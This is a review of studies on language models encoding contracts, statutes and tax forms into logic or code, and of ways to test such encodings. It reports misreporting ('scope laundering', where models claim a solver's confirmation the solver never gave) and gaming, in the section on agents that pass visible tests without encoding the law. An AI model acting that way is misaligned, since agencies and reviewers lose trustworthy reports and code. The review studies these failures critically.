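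Some of the new labels are debatable. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang's group labelled it neutral on whether confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, although speech is plainly a way of disclosing something. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels (Cohen's kappa 0.627), and most disagreements were over whether to label an example entailment or neutral. A logician decided the disputed cases. The figure of 109 therefore depends partly on how strictly these people read and would probably change with other annotators.

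For some of the examples that had become neutral, the group wrote a second version of the statement that the passage clearly supported or contradicted. This brought the dataset to 610 examples. (The label totals in the paper add up to 500, which matches neither 400 nor 610.)

#### Accuracy with and without a solver

The group then tested five models on the dataset in four ways. In the plain version, the model received the annotators' guidelines and chose a label. In the structured version, it received a longer prompt with the steps for translating text into logic, but still answered directly. In the other two versions, the model translated the passage and the statement into logical formulas. The model judged the formulas itself in one version, and the solver Z3 judged them in the other. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%.

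| Model | Plain prompt | Structured prompt | Formulas, judged by the model | Formulas, judged by Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy. Three models were most accurate when they wrote formulas and judged them themselves, but DeepSeek and GPT-OSS did better with the plain prompt. All five were less accurate when the solver judged the formulas than when the model did.

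The solver's low score is partly due to code that didn't work. DeepSeek produced no usable code for 23.6% of the examples, and each of these counted as a wrong answer. Excluding them would raise its score from 45% to about 59%. These failures are easy to notice, so they matter less in practice than wrong answers that look right.

The plain prompt and the solver differed in their remaining mistakes. With the plain prompt, models labelled a neutral example as entailment in 12% to 30% of all cases, because they filled in the missing assumption. The solver did this less often for every model, since it uses only what the formulas contain. It more often made the opposite mistake of labelling a supported statement neutral, usually because the model had left a necessary link out of the formulas.

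#### Claiming a formal result

The most serious of the three failures Wang's group identifies is what they call scope laundering. The model presents a label as if it came from the solver, but the solver returns "neutral" when the researchers run the formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding examples with invalid formulas, Qwen's rate was 28.6%.

Suppose an agent's code for the heating allowance uses mismatched names for the same fact, so the exception for tenants with heating in their rent never applies. If the agent is asked to confirm with a solver that these tenants get nothing, it might answer that the solver has confirmed it. The answer describes the law correctly, but the program will pay those tenants €300.

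Claude's own judgments were correct more often than the solver's results from its formulas, so a laundered answer can be right. That might be good enough for somebody who only wants to know what a contract means, but an agency will run the code, so it needs to know what the code does. It can avoid laundering by having the testing software save the solver's output directly instead of asking the model to report it. Wang's group describes the step in its experiment as the model's own reasoning over the formulas, so laundering rates may be lower for an agent that must use a working solver.

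In the second failure, implicit constraint blindness, the formulas by contrast settle the question and the solver gets it right, but the model overlooks a constraint they contain. Rates ranged from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude. The models had particular trouble with general rules expressed indirectly, such as "there is no recipient who may keep a copy", which means that every recipient is forbidden to keep one.

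The third failure is faulty solver code. Models mixed up types of object, misused "for all" and "there exists", or combined two notations. Each model had three attempts to repair its code using the error messages. After that, 28.7% of Llama's examples still lacked usable code, compared with none of Claude's.

The models also invented premises. One contract said only that a party must return materials on request within a number of days left blank in the text. In their formulas, the models added permissions, further duties to return material, and a clause about obligations surviving the end of the contract. The prompt had partly encouraged this by instructing them to write out assumptions that are usual in contracts. Wang's group proposes, but hasn't tested, a more controlled method in which a solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral answer and a lawyer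 decides whether to accept them.

The experiment's rates can't be applied to statutes, because it covers short passages from one kind of contract and the models labelled statements instead of writing programs that an agency would use. But it does show that a correct answer from a model is poor evidence that the model's formal version of the text is correct.

### Mistakes in the code and in its tests

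*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) describes silent errors that a motivated reviewer missed. In one long session, Wiles asked the 11 January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to translate four English rules into a logic for obligations, written in Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about the world. Wiles accepted all four translations and discovered only while preparing the paper that three were wrong.

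One rule says that people must leave the room if they wear no tie or are blond. The model wrote a function to apply the rule and four tests:

| Person | Tie | Blond | Must leave under the rule | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | yes | no | no | yes |
| Bob | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Charlie | no | no | yes | yes |
| Diana | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The function returned "yes" for everybody. Three of the four people did have to leave, so the results looked fine at a glance. The function also gave the right answer, by coincidence, to a later question about James, who was blond and had no tie.

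Under another rule, a manager's secretary must write each of the manager's duties in the agenda. After three rounds of correction, the code still didn't check whether anyone was a manager. In a comment beside one of its tests, the model wrote that Dave's secretary should have no duty because Dave isn't a manager. The program gave her the duty anyway, and neither Wiles nor the model noticed the contradiction.

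The most impressive-looking translation used live satellite data to check a rule that satellites must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The model used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores altitude, so the code would treat a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station as zero kilometres away.

The remaining rule, that every man must run, worked as intended but had a design flaw, because the code labelled anyone it received as a man without checking. Before these four, the model had made up an example that called a nonexistent function, `ValidLicenseQ`. That mistake was easy to catch because the code didn't run.

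Tests can also fail when the code is correct. Wiles also encoded a contract for an imaginary robot guard dog, which had to stop intruders at night, stay within 200 metres of the house, and was allowed to use a taser. The rules gave correct results, but several of the original tests failed because they required every rule to return the same conclusion, although the rules dealt with different duties. These faulty tests were less dangerous than the tie test, which gave nobody a reason to look for a mistake. A failed test makes somebody look for the cause, so the only loss was some time.

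Four translations, with three errors among them, are too few to estimate an error rate. Wiles also ran only one old model, ran it once, and was the only judge, and calls the study exploratory. But the study shows that wrong code can go unnoticed by both its author and a careful reader, even when a test that exposes the mistake is on the page.

### When "no" isn't "not"

Steffes and Sasdelli tested a narrower problem, the denial of "if" sentences, in *Catch the Platypus!* (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Translating Natural Legal Language*). In standard logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Denying it therefore asserts that P is true and Q is false, which is often much more than a speaker means.

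Researchers wrote four short dialogues in which one person denies an "if" sentence, and asked GPT-5, Llama 3.3 and LogicLinguist (a translation tool that uses GPT-4o) to translate them into logic. They gave each system a simple prompt and a longer one that warned about negated "if" sentences, producing six results per dialogue.

| Question that gets the answer "no" | What the "no" means | Correct results |
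|---|---|---|
| Will Eve be happy if Bob writes a poem? | If Bob writes one, Eve won't be happy | 2 of 6 |
| Does being at the crime scene imply guilt? | One doesn't settle the other | 0 of 6 |
| If Tweety is a bird, can it fly? | Tweety is a bird and can't fly | 4 of 6 |
| If a platypus is a mammal, is it unable to lay eggs? | It is a mammal and does lay eggs | 6 of 6 |

Of the 24 results, 12 were correct, four with the simple prompt and eight with the longer one. In the crime scene dialogue, a judge tells an attorney that the client's presence at the scene doesn't imply guilt. Every model encoded this as the negation of "if the client was at the scene, the client is guilty", which logically implies that the client was at the scene and is innocent. GPT-5 and LogicLinguist gave this formula even though their responses noted that the judge hadn't meant that.

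That dialogue is a harsh test. The attorney rephrases the question as a logical denial and the judge agrees, so the models' formula does match the words. Steffes and Sasdelli also doubt whether the judge's answer needs a formula at all.

Statutes contain similar sentences. Suppose the heating law added that receiving a pension does not mean a household exceeds the income limit. Encoding this as a plain denial would state that the household receives a pension and is under the limit, whatever its income. The faithful encoding adds no rule, because the sentence only blocks an inference. The study used dialogues, not statutes, and four examples can't show how often models would make this mistake in a real law.

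### Do stronger models make fewer silent errors?

The choice of model clearly affects accuracy where the rules are mostly arithmetic. When Han and colleagues had models translate tax forms into code in a single pass, the program from GPT-5.5 at a medium setting got 17.5% of test returns right, and the one from GPT-6 got 95%. Programs from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which are also recent models, got 52.5% and 55%. The IRS instructions for these forms had already settled most questions of interpretation, so the results are weak evidence of how well models translate vague or ambiguous provisions.

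Better instructions can also remove an error. An early prompt used by Horner's group led a model to write that a company must close a complaint once the customer consents, when the company is allowed to close it but doesn't have to. The mistake didn't recur with later prompts.

Models' handling of exceptions is improving less predictably. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) gave models invented rules for certifying spacecraft, with exceptions to exceptions, and asked them to decide cases directly. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 7 of 68 cases wrong, each time rejecting somebody who qualified. When those seven cases were repeated ten times each, the model got them wrong every time. A prompt that drew attention to the exceptions cut the wrong rejections to four but produced 20 wrong approvals. By April, the error rate under the same model name had fallen from 10% to 1.5%.

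Simpson and colleagues work for a company with its own rule engine, which gives them an interest in showing that models are unreliable. Also, the models they tested applied the rules directly, without writing code. Still, the results suggest that errors with nested exceptions can decrease quickly, and that a prompt meant to fix one error can cause others. An agency that saves its encoding is protected from sudden changes in the model until it asks the model for a new version of the encoding.

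*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) gives some evidence about which errors are hardest to remove. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 encoded 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, restated the code in prose and encoded that prose again. For 26 rules, none of the repair methods could make the two encodings match. The causes included nested "and" and "or" conditions, exceptions that came back with the opposite meaning, numerical limits that depended on another fact, and details that the fixed vocabulary had no term for. This count doesn't include every error, because a condition missing from both encodings would go unnoticed.

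Of these studies, only Han's tax experiment tested the strongest models of late 2026. Current models probably make fewer obvious errors, such as a function that returns "yes" for everyone. Unstated assumptions are harder to fix, because even a more capable model can't find in the text what the legislature left out. It can only make a better guess at how a court would fill the gap.

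## Checking by tests: known answers and related cases

An agency that receives an AI-written encoding can run it on cases whose correct results somebody has already worked out. For the heating allowance (income below €20,000, a member aged 65 or older, heating not included in the rent), a tester might begin with five households:

| Income last year | Oldest member | Heating in rent | Expected result |
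|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000 | 70 | no | €300 |
| €19,999 | 65 | no | €300 |
| €20,000 | 65 | no | €0 |
| €15,000 | 64 | no | €0 |
| €15,000 | 70 | yes | €0 |

The third household would expose a program with `<=` instead of `<`, and the fifth a program without the exception.

Simpson and colleagues use this method for their company's rule engine. Subject experts write cases for each legal section, including some that exercise exceptions to exceptions, and the software reruns every case when somebody changes a rule. If a case fails, the author gets a report showing which condition gave the wrong result. The experts can test only the situations they think of. For example, the five households above wouldn't expose a program that uses this year's income, because none of them has a different income for each year.

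### Where the expected results come from

Working out the expected result of a test case means interpreting the law. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) describes how some public agencies have departments that do this by hand. The staff invent cases, work out the results from the legal text and compare them with the software's output. They have to revisit the cases when the law changes. For most laws nobody has done this work, so there is no trusted set of answers to test against, which software testers call the oracle problem.

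Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) report in *TaxCalcBench* that even for US income tax, neither the IRS nor the states provide an answer key. They work at Column Tax, a tax software company, and published 51 of its internal test cases, all invented federal returns for 2024. The company's tax software analysts wrote the cases by hand, and its own calculation engine verified them.

A single line of a tax return can have two plausible answers. For a head of household with a taxable income of $26,000, the tax brackets give 10% of the first $16,550 plus 12% of the remaining $9,450, or $2,789. But under the IRS instructions, anyone with a taxable income below $100,000 must look the tax up in a table, which lists $2,792 for incomes from $26,000 to $26,050. A tester has to know which method the IRS requires before marking either answer wrong. When Bock and colleagues had models fill in the returns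 directly, the best one got 32% exactly right, and 52% if they allowed a $5 difference on each line. Much of that gap came from models using the brackets instead of the table.

Bae lists several substitutes that researchers have found for an answer key: the administration's own code, a calculator, the encodings themselves and single official outcomes. A Catala program for French family benefits matched the official simulator, and the work also revealed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits. But a match with an agency's simulator shows only that the new program does what the agency already does.

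### Rebuilding US tax forms cell by cell

Han and colleagues had much better test material than most projects. A tax form consists of numbered cells, and a completed sample return gives the right value for every cell as well as the final tax. They used this to build their 10,000-line tax program in five steps:

1. An ordinary program extracts the cells from the PDF forms and creates an empty function for each one.
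2. A language model fills in the functions from the IRS instructions. It writes in Lean, a programming language in which people can also prove statements about programs.
3. The system runs the program on a repair set, which consists of sample returns from OpenTaxSolver with at most two for each form, and compares every cell with the expected value.
4. If a cell is wrong, a model rewrites that cell's function and leaves the rest alone. The system repeats this for up to 20 rounds.
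5. The researchers freeze the program and run it once on the returns from Column Tax.

Comparing cells matters because errors spread. Some cells depend on a chain of 30 earlier calculations, so a wrong final amount says little about where the mistake is. The researchers compared their method with ordinary self-debugging, in which the model gets feedback from running the program and revises it as a whole. They also had some models work out the returns directly, without writing a program. The table gives the share of 2025 returns with every checked cell correct:

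| Model | Direct answer with web search | Code in one pass | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

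Han and colleagues summarise their results as 66% for the most advanced model and 100% for their method. The first score is for GPT-6 answering directly, and the second is for GPT-6 writing a program and then repairing it. Most of the gain came from writing the program, since GPT-6's first draft already scored 95%. Self-debugging corrected the remaining errors just as well.

Self-debugging beat cell-by-cell repair for three of the seven models and tied with it for three. Cell-by-cell repair won only with GPT-5.5, but by a wide margin. That result reversed on the 2024 returns, where self-debugging scored 72.5% and cell-by-cell repair scored 35.3%. GPT-5.5 had failed to encode the line that calculates the refund, so every return with a refund was wrong even though 91% of the cells were right.

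A better argument for the method is that it never lowered a program's score in either year. Self-debugging lowered two programs' scores on the 2024 returns, GPT-6's from 100% to 86.3% and Opus 5.5's from 92.2% to 76.5%. An agency that already has a nearly correct program might reasonably prefer the method that changes one function at a time.

#### How much the 100% covers

The percentages for 2025 don't fit the 51 returns that the researchers say they used, though the 2024 percentages do. Getting 48 of 51 right gives 94.1% and getting 49 right gives 96.1%, so no program could score 95%. All the scores for generated code are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests 40 returns, and the scores for direct answers are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50. The 66% and 100% being compared are therefore probably based on different numbers of returns. That may be harmless, but it would matter if the missing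 returns were difficult.

A program can also get all 40 test returns right and still get others wrong. If it got 7% of all returns wrong, it would have about a one in twenty chance of passing 40 randomly chosen ones.

Han and colleagues write that certified accountants prepared the test returns and that the set includes state returns, whereas Bock and colleagues write that software analysts prepared them and that all of them are federal. Whether the set includes state returns affects what the score means, because 720 of the 1,019 cells that the models had to write belong to state forms. If the returns are all federal, they can't have tested most of the program.

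Tests can also miss parts of a function that they do run. The 2025 limit on deducting state and local taxes, simplified here from the generated program, is an example:

```python
def deduction_limit(income):
    reduced = 40000 - 0.30 * max(0, income - 500000)
    return max(10000, reduced)
```

For a taxpayer with an income of $80,000, this gives $40,000. It would give the same amount if the model had written 0.03 instead of 0.30, because the rate has no effect until income passes $500,000. Only a test with an income above that threshold would expose the mistake. Programmers measure this problem with branch coverage, the share of the alternative paths through a program that the tests run. The 2024 repair set reached 94.6% of the cells but only 44% of the branches, and the final test returns reached 73%. The score of 100% does not show whether the remaining branches are correct.

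Han and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on sample returns. They picked 50 cells at random and had Claude Code, an AI agent, either prove that Opus 5.5's function was equivalent to the one in their reference program or find an input on which the two differed. It proved 43 equivalent. In six of the other seven, the error was in Opus 5.5's code. For example, its code for a Virginia form looked for the label `SpouseDOB`, but the label in the input file ended with a colon (`SpouseDOB:`), so the code never counted a spouse as 65 or older. The seventh error was in the reference program, which gave widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions say $200,000.

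#### Why forms are easier than statutes

These results come from an easy kind of legal text. The IRS writes its forms for ordinary taxpayers, splits the calculation into small steps, and puts each year's changes into a new edition. Someone encoding the statute would have to assemble the same rules from amendments and cross-references, choose the intermediate steps, and decide what the terms mean.

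A program that follows the form inherits the IRS's answers to those questions, including any that a court would reject. Forms and instructions have less legal authority than the statutes and regulations they implement, as Han and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparing related cases

A tester who doesn't know the correct answers may still know how the result should change between two cases. Blind people in the US get a larger standard deduction, so a blind taxpayer should never owe more than a sighted one who is otherwise identical. Such a rule is called a metamorphic relation, and checking it can expose errors in the code.

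Simple relations let many errors through. For a single person, US tax was 10% on the first $11,600 of taxable income and 12% on the next part. Suppose a program wrongly charges 12% on everything:

| Taxable income | Correct tax | Tax at a flat 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $800 | $960 |
| $11,600 | $1,160 | $1,392 |
| $20,000 | $2,168 | $2,400 |

The faulty program satisfies the relation that a higher income never means less tax, but a tester can catch it by comparing how fast the tax rises. The correct tax rises by 10 cents per extra dollar between $8,000 and $11,600, and by an average of 11.4 cents between $8,000 and $20,000. The faulty program adds 12 cents per dollar over both ranges, so it fails a test that requires a higher average when the range extends past the $11,600 threshold.

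Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, call this a higher-order relation because it compares more than two cases. They also test for steady increases and for caps. For example, a US education credit covers all of the first $2,000 of expenses and a quarter of the next $2,000, so the credit should rise dollar for dollar at first, then more slowly, and stop rising once expenses reach $4,000.

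A relation is a claim about the law, and it can be wrong. Because the Earned Income Tax Credit grows with earnings at low incomes, a person who earns more can owe less after the credit, so a correct program would fail the simple income test. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues' threshold test works, but two of their other formulas have mistakes. One requires a blind taxpayer to owe strictly less than a similar sighted one, which a correct program can't satisfy when both owe nothing. Another requires the difference between two rates of increase to be less than 12 percentage points. They write that it rejects flat rates, but a flat rate has a difference of zero and passes.

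Comparing the results of related cases also doesn't check whether the actual amounts are correct. A program that wrongly charged 10% and then 13% would still pass the threshold test.

#### Agents that look for violations

Synedrion uses several agents to write tax software. One agent turns IRS publications into structured data and a specification for each function. Coding agents write the functions in Python, and a senior coding agent reviews them. A testing agent proposes related taxpayer cases, runs the code on them, and reports violations for the senior agent to fix.

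The team tried six tasks for tax year 2021, from basic tax brackets to retirement payouts with early-withdrawal penalties. They generated ten programs for each setting and tested them against a reference program they had written by hand. The table shows the share of test cases that the worst of the ten programs passed on the hardest task, retirement payouts:

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
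|---|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted to reason first | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Agents without metamorphic tests | 45% | 72% | 78% |
| Agents with pairwise relations | 55% | 83% | 86% |
| Agents with higher-order relations | 69% | 88% | 93% |

Most of the improvement came from dividing the work among agents, before any metamorphic testing. The tests then added 15 to 24 percentage points, but raised the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used on this task from about 111,000 to 450,000. Some of the tests' benefit may come simply from extra rounds of correction, since no version used the same number of tokens on ordinary debugging.

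The three models are now old, and a current model would need less help with tasks like these. Metamorphic relations are still useful with stronger models because the oracle problem doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

### Generating test cases from the code

A tester who invents cases by hand can overlook unusual combinations of facts. Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat, a tool that finds such combinations in Catala programs using concolic execution, which mixes concrete runs with symbolic reasoning.

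One of their examples is a made-up income tax of 20%. Households with an income of $10,000 or less pay 10%, and households with three or more children pay 15%. The tool starts with an arbitrary household, such as one with an income of $50,000 and no children. As the program runs, the tool records the conditions that determined its path, here an income above $10,000 and fewer than three children. It then reverses one of them and asks a solver for a household that fits. It runs the program on that household and repeats the process until it has covered every possible path:

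| Income | Children | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0 | 20% |
| $10,000 | 0 | 10% |
| $50,000 | 3 | 15% |
| $10,000 | 3 | Conflict: two exceptions apply |

The rules don't specify which exception has priority for the household with a low income and three children. The tool found this gap without needing an expected result, and it can detect conflicts, missing results and crashes such as a division by zero in the same way.

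CUTECat also works on real law. It generated 186,390 test cases in less than seven hours of computing time for the French housing benefits program, which has 19,655 lines including the legal text.

For most test cases the program returns an ordinary amount, and a lawyer has to decide whether it is correct. At one minute each, checking all 186,390 cases would take over 3,000 hours. Goutagny and colleagues designed the tool to produce cases that lawyers can read easily, but an agency would still have to choose a sample to check.

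The tool also can't find a rule that nobody encoded, because a missing exception leaves no path in the code to explore. Generated cases therefore work best alongside tests that people write from the statute.

### Using another program as the judge

A tester can take thousands of answers from an existing program instead of asking lawyers for them. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) compares language models' estimates of US taxes and benefits for 100 households, covering 18 kinds of output, with the results from PolicyEngine's own software. Of the 46 models ranked by 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol came first, matching the software exactly on 95.0% of answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 93.7%.

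The models answer directly, so the ranking doesn't measure how well they write encodings. The ranking also depends on technical settings. The benchmark required some models to use an answer format that switched off extended reasoning in Claude Opus 5, which scored 84% with this requirement and 90% without it.

Averages like these can hide concentrated errors. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, scores tax-filing agents field by field and traces each field to the rules that determine it. Claude Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its overall average. An encoding with the same pattern could score well overall and still give wrong results to most people who claim one deduction.

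The reference program needs checking too, since either it or the model could be wrong when they disagree, and they could share an error when they agree. The available evidence suggests that such errors are common enough to change results.

Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks that test how well models apply written rules. In one of them, a tax form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. The reference program left out the zero rule, so for one taxpayer it carried forward −$1,090 and calculated a refund of $387 instead of a payment of $703. Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 241 to 261 correct, with no change in its responses.

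A reference program can also be wrong while giving the right answer. In one case from another benchmark, Alice supports her father Bob, and the law allows $2,000 for each of them. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, which still gave the correct total of $4,000. It would pass any test that compared only totals, but it would be wrong for a taxpayer with no dependants. A second program in the same benchmark correctly accepted the tax amount it was given but would also have accepted two wrong amounts.

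The software that compares the answers can also fail. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it turned $259,487.13 into $25,948,713 and marked a correct answer wrong. After Xiao and Cai fixed this bug and another in how the scorer handled zero, the scores of three models rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

Rerunning a reference program does not reveal its errors, because it repeats them. Comparing it with another program works better, but only if the two were written independently. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues spot-checked their reference program against OpenTaxSolver, which had once misapplied the eligibility rules for the Earned Income Tax Credit. When results differ, the most useful response is to go back to the legal text. The researchers did this in each of the cases above, where automatically treating the reference program as right would have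 preserved its errors.

### Passing the tests without encoding the rule

An agent that can see the tests may satisfy them without encoding the law. This function passes all five tests at the start of this section:

```python
def heating_allowance(income, oldest, heating_in_rent):
    if not heating_in_rent and (income, oldest) in [(15000, 70), (19999, 65)]:
        return 300
    return 0
```

It pays nothing to a 71-year-old with an income of €15,000. A reviewer would notice such an obvious list, but an agent can overfit to the tests in less visible ways. If a test household wrongly receives €300, the agent might add a condition that happens to exclude it, such as a minimum household size, instead of the exception in the law. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an agent that revises code until the tests pass will accept any change that makes them pass. The GDPR agents sometimes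 similarly fitted their facts to the expected answer.

The usual protection is to hold back some tests and run them only after the agent has finished. A program that memorised the visible cases will then fail on the new ones. Han and colleagues did this, and their held-out returns came from a different organisation than the repair set. GPT-5.5's score on the 2025 returns rose from 17.5% to 95%. Because the repair set didn't contain those returns, the rise is good evidence that the repairs mostly corrected real errors.

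The separation wasn't complete, however. Han and colleagues write that the system never saw the held-out returns during generation or repair, but their repair prompt includes the benchmark's name. It also includes the information that the reference program often rounds to whole dollars only when `isTaxCalcBenchInput` is true, and one version suggests copying that pattern. The prompt doesn't contain any taxpayer's data or results, and the two sets of returns do follow different rounding conventions. But it gives the model information about how the final test works, and it encourages code that treats test returns differently from others, which no tax rule does.

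Once an agency sends failures on held-out tests back to the agent, those tests become part of the repair set, and the agency needs new ones for an unbiased score. Metamorphic relations and generated cases help because they can supply new households each time, although someone still has to provide the expected result where no relation applies.

Who writes the tests matters as well as who sees them. If one team bases both the visible and the hidden cases on the same reading of "income", an encoding can pass every test with the wrong definition. Separate authors who each work from the legal text are more likely to disagree. So are separate agents, one writing the rules and the other the tests, if they run on different models. An agency could ask a welfare adviser and its own policy staff to write cases independently, then look first at the households for which they expect different amounts.

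## Checking without an answer key: roundtrips and rival encodings

Metamorphic relations and tests with known answers both require someone to know something about the correct results in advance. Two methods from 2026 don't, because they compare encodings with each other. In a roundtrip check, a model describes its own encoding, a second encoding is made from that description, and a solver compares the two. In a comparison of rival encodings, several models encode the same provision, and a solver looks for cases where their encodings give different results.

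### How the roundtrip works

Amrollahi and colleagues describe the roundtrip as three translations, starting from a legal text `x`:

```
y1 = T1(x)     encode the legal text
x' = T2(y1)    translate the code back into prose
y2 = T3(x')    encode that prose
```

The solver then searches for a case where the two encodings give different results (`not (y1 = y2)`). The rule passes if the solver proves that no such case exists and fails if it finds one.

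The model makes each translation in a separate call with no memory of the others, so at the third step it can't copy the first encoding. Every step uses the same fixed vocabulary of about 200 terms, such as `speed` and `on_roadway`, which prevents mismatched names for the same fact.

A failed check also starts a repair. Suppose the first encoding of the heating allowance correctly excludes households whose rent includes heating, but the new prose wrongly includes them. The second encoding then reverses the exception, and the solver finds a household on which the two encodings disagree. A model receives all four texts and checks the translations in order until it finds one that changed the meaning, here `T2`. It explains the mistake, another model call redoes that translation with the explanation in the prompt, and the system repeats every later step. The system makes up to three repair attempts.

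### Results for 227 Texas rules

Amrollahi's group ran the check on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules with two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared their repair method with a cruder one that redoes the whole roundtrip from the legal text. The table shows the share of rules that passed:

| Rules | Model | No repair | Redo everything | Diagnose and repair | Diagnose with Claude, repair with GPT |
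|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 44.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% | – |
| Traffic | GPT | 61.3% | 84.7% | 82.7% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude | 62.3% | 81.8% | 85.7% | – |
| Wildlife | GPT | 67.1% | 85.5% | 78.9% | 94.7% |

GPT did worse with diagnosis than without it because it usually blamed the first translation, in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic and 97% for wildlife. Most of this came from the instruction to check the steps in order. When the researchers told it to consider all three steps together, those shares fell to 9% and 16%. Letting Claude do the diagnosis also solved the problem. Claude's small lead with diagnosis on the wildlife rules is less certain, because in two reruns the cruder method passed just as many on average.

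These percentages measure agreement between two encodings, so a repair can raise them without changing `y1`, the encoding an agency would use. Only a repair of `T1` changes `y1`. Claude located the fault in a later translation in about three quarters of its traffic diagnoses and two thirds of its wildlife diagnoses, so much of the rise from 45% to 85% probably came from repairs to the check that left the code unchanged.

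A small human review supports this. One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, read 25 of Claude's first encodings without knowing which had passed the roundtrip check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor flaw. Of the 11 that failed, eight were also faithful and three had minor flaws, so in this sample a failed roundtrip usually didn't indicate a flaw in the encoding itself.

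The group's main evidence that the check tracks meaning comes from a separate program, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It compared each original rule with the prose that `T2` produced. The group counted a rule as having drifted if the program found the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After repair, rules that failed the roundtrip drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed:

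| Rules | Model | Drift among rules that passed | Drift among rules that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude | 12 of 128 (9.4%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Traffic | GPT | 17 of 124 (13.7%) | 9 of 26 (34.6%) |
| Wildlife | Claude | 16 of 66 (24.2%) | 5 of 11 (45.5%) |
| Wildlife | GPT | 12 of 60 (20.0%) | 6 of 16 (37.5%) |

The difference is in the same direction in all four rows, and it existed before any repair, at 24.1% against 15.1% overall. The ratios for individual rows are fragile, though. In the first row, the gap would have disappeared if one fewer of the 22 failures had drifted. Also, 15% of the rules that passed still drifted, so Amrollahi and colleagues treat passing as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful encoding.

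Even "necessary" is too strong. A faithful encoding can fail because of a mistake in a later translation, as the eight false alarms show.

### A dropped condition that passes

Suppose the model drops the age condition when it first encodes the original heating provision:

```
x    income below €20,000 and a member aged 65 or older
y1   income < 20000
x'   "A household qualifies if its income was below €20,000."
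y2   income < 20000
```

The solver proves that `y1` and `y2` are equivalent, and the rule passes. The program would pay every poor household, whatever its members' ages. The result is different if the same condition disappears later:

| Translation that drops the age condition | First encoding | Roundtrip result |
|---|---|---|
| `T1`, from law to code | Wrong | Passes |
| `T2`, from code to prose | Right | Fails |
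| `T3`, from prose to code | Right | Fails |

The check passes the one wrong encoding and fails both right ones. After the first step, the system never returns to the legal text, so the solver can only detect meaning lost between `y1` and `y2`. If a model made the last two translations perfectly, every encoding would pass, including one of a different law. Better models could therefore make the roundtrip less informative. It is probably useful now because a model that mishandles a rule at one step tends to mishandle it at others, so a failure marks the rule as difficult.

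In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how many translation errors such checks miss. They took correct logical translations of English sentences and made a single change to each, such as deleting a condition, reversing an "if" or adding a "not". Then they had small language models apply several checks to the correct and altered versions. Two of the three datasets contain simple sentences about invented people, animals and categories. Clark and Katz wrote the third to be difficult, with seven to ten logical terms in each item.

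| Check | Simple sentences (ProofWriter) | Simple sentences (PrOntoQA) | Long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundtrip with a solver | accepts 90% of right, rejects 22% of wrong | accepts 94%, rejects 16% | accepts 1%, rejects 99% |
| Clause-by-clause comparison | accepts 53%, rejects 86% | accepts 98%, rejects 98% | accepts 59%, rejects 68% |
| One model judging directly | accepts 80%, rejects 98% | accepts 95%, rejects 98% | accepts 99%, rejects 50% |

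The roundtrip accepted about four in five wrong formulas for simple sentences. For long sentences, it rejected almost all formulas, because the models could no longer reproduce a formula they had just described. A stronger model would reproduce more of the long formulas, so the roundtrip would presumably accept more of the wrong ones too.

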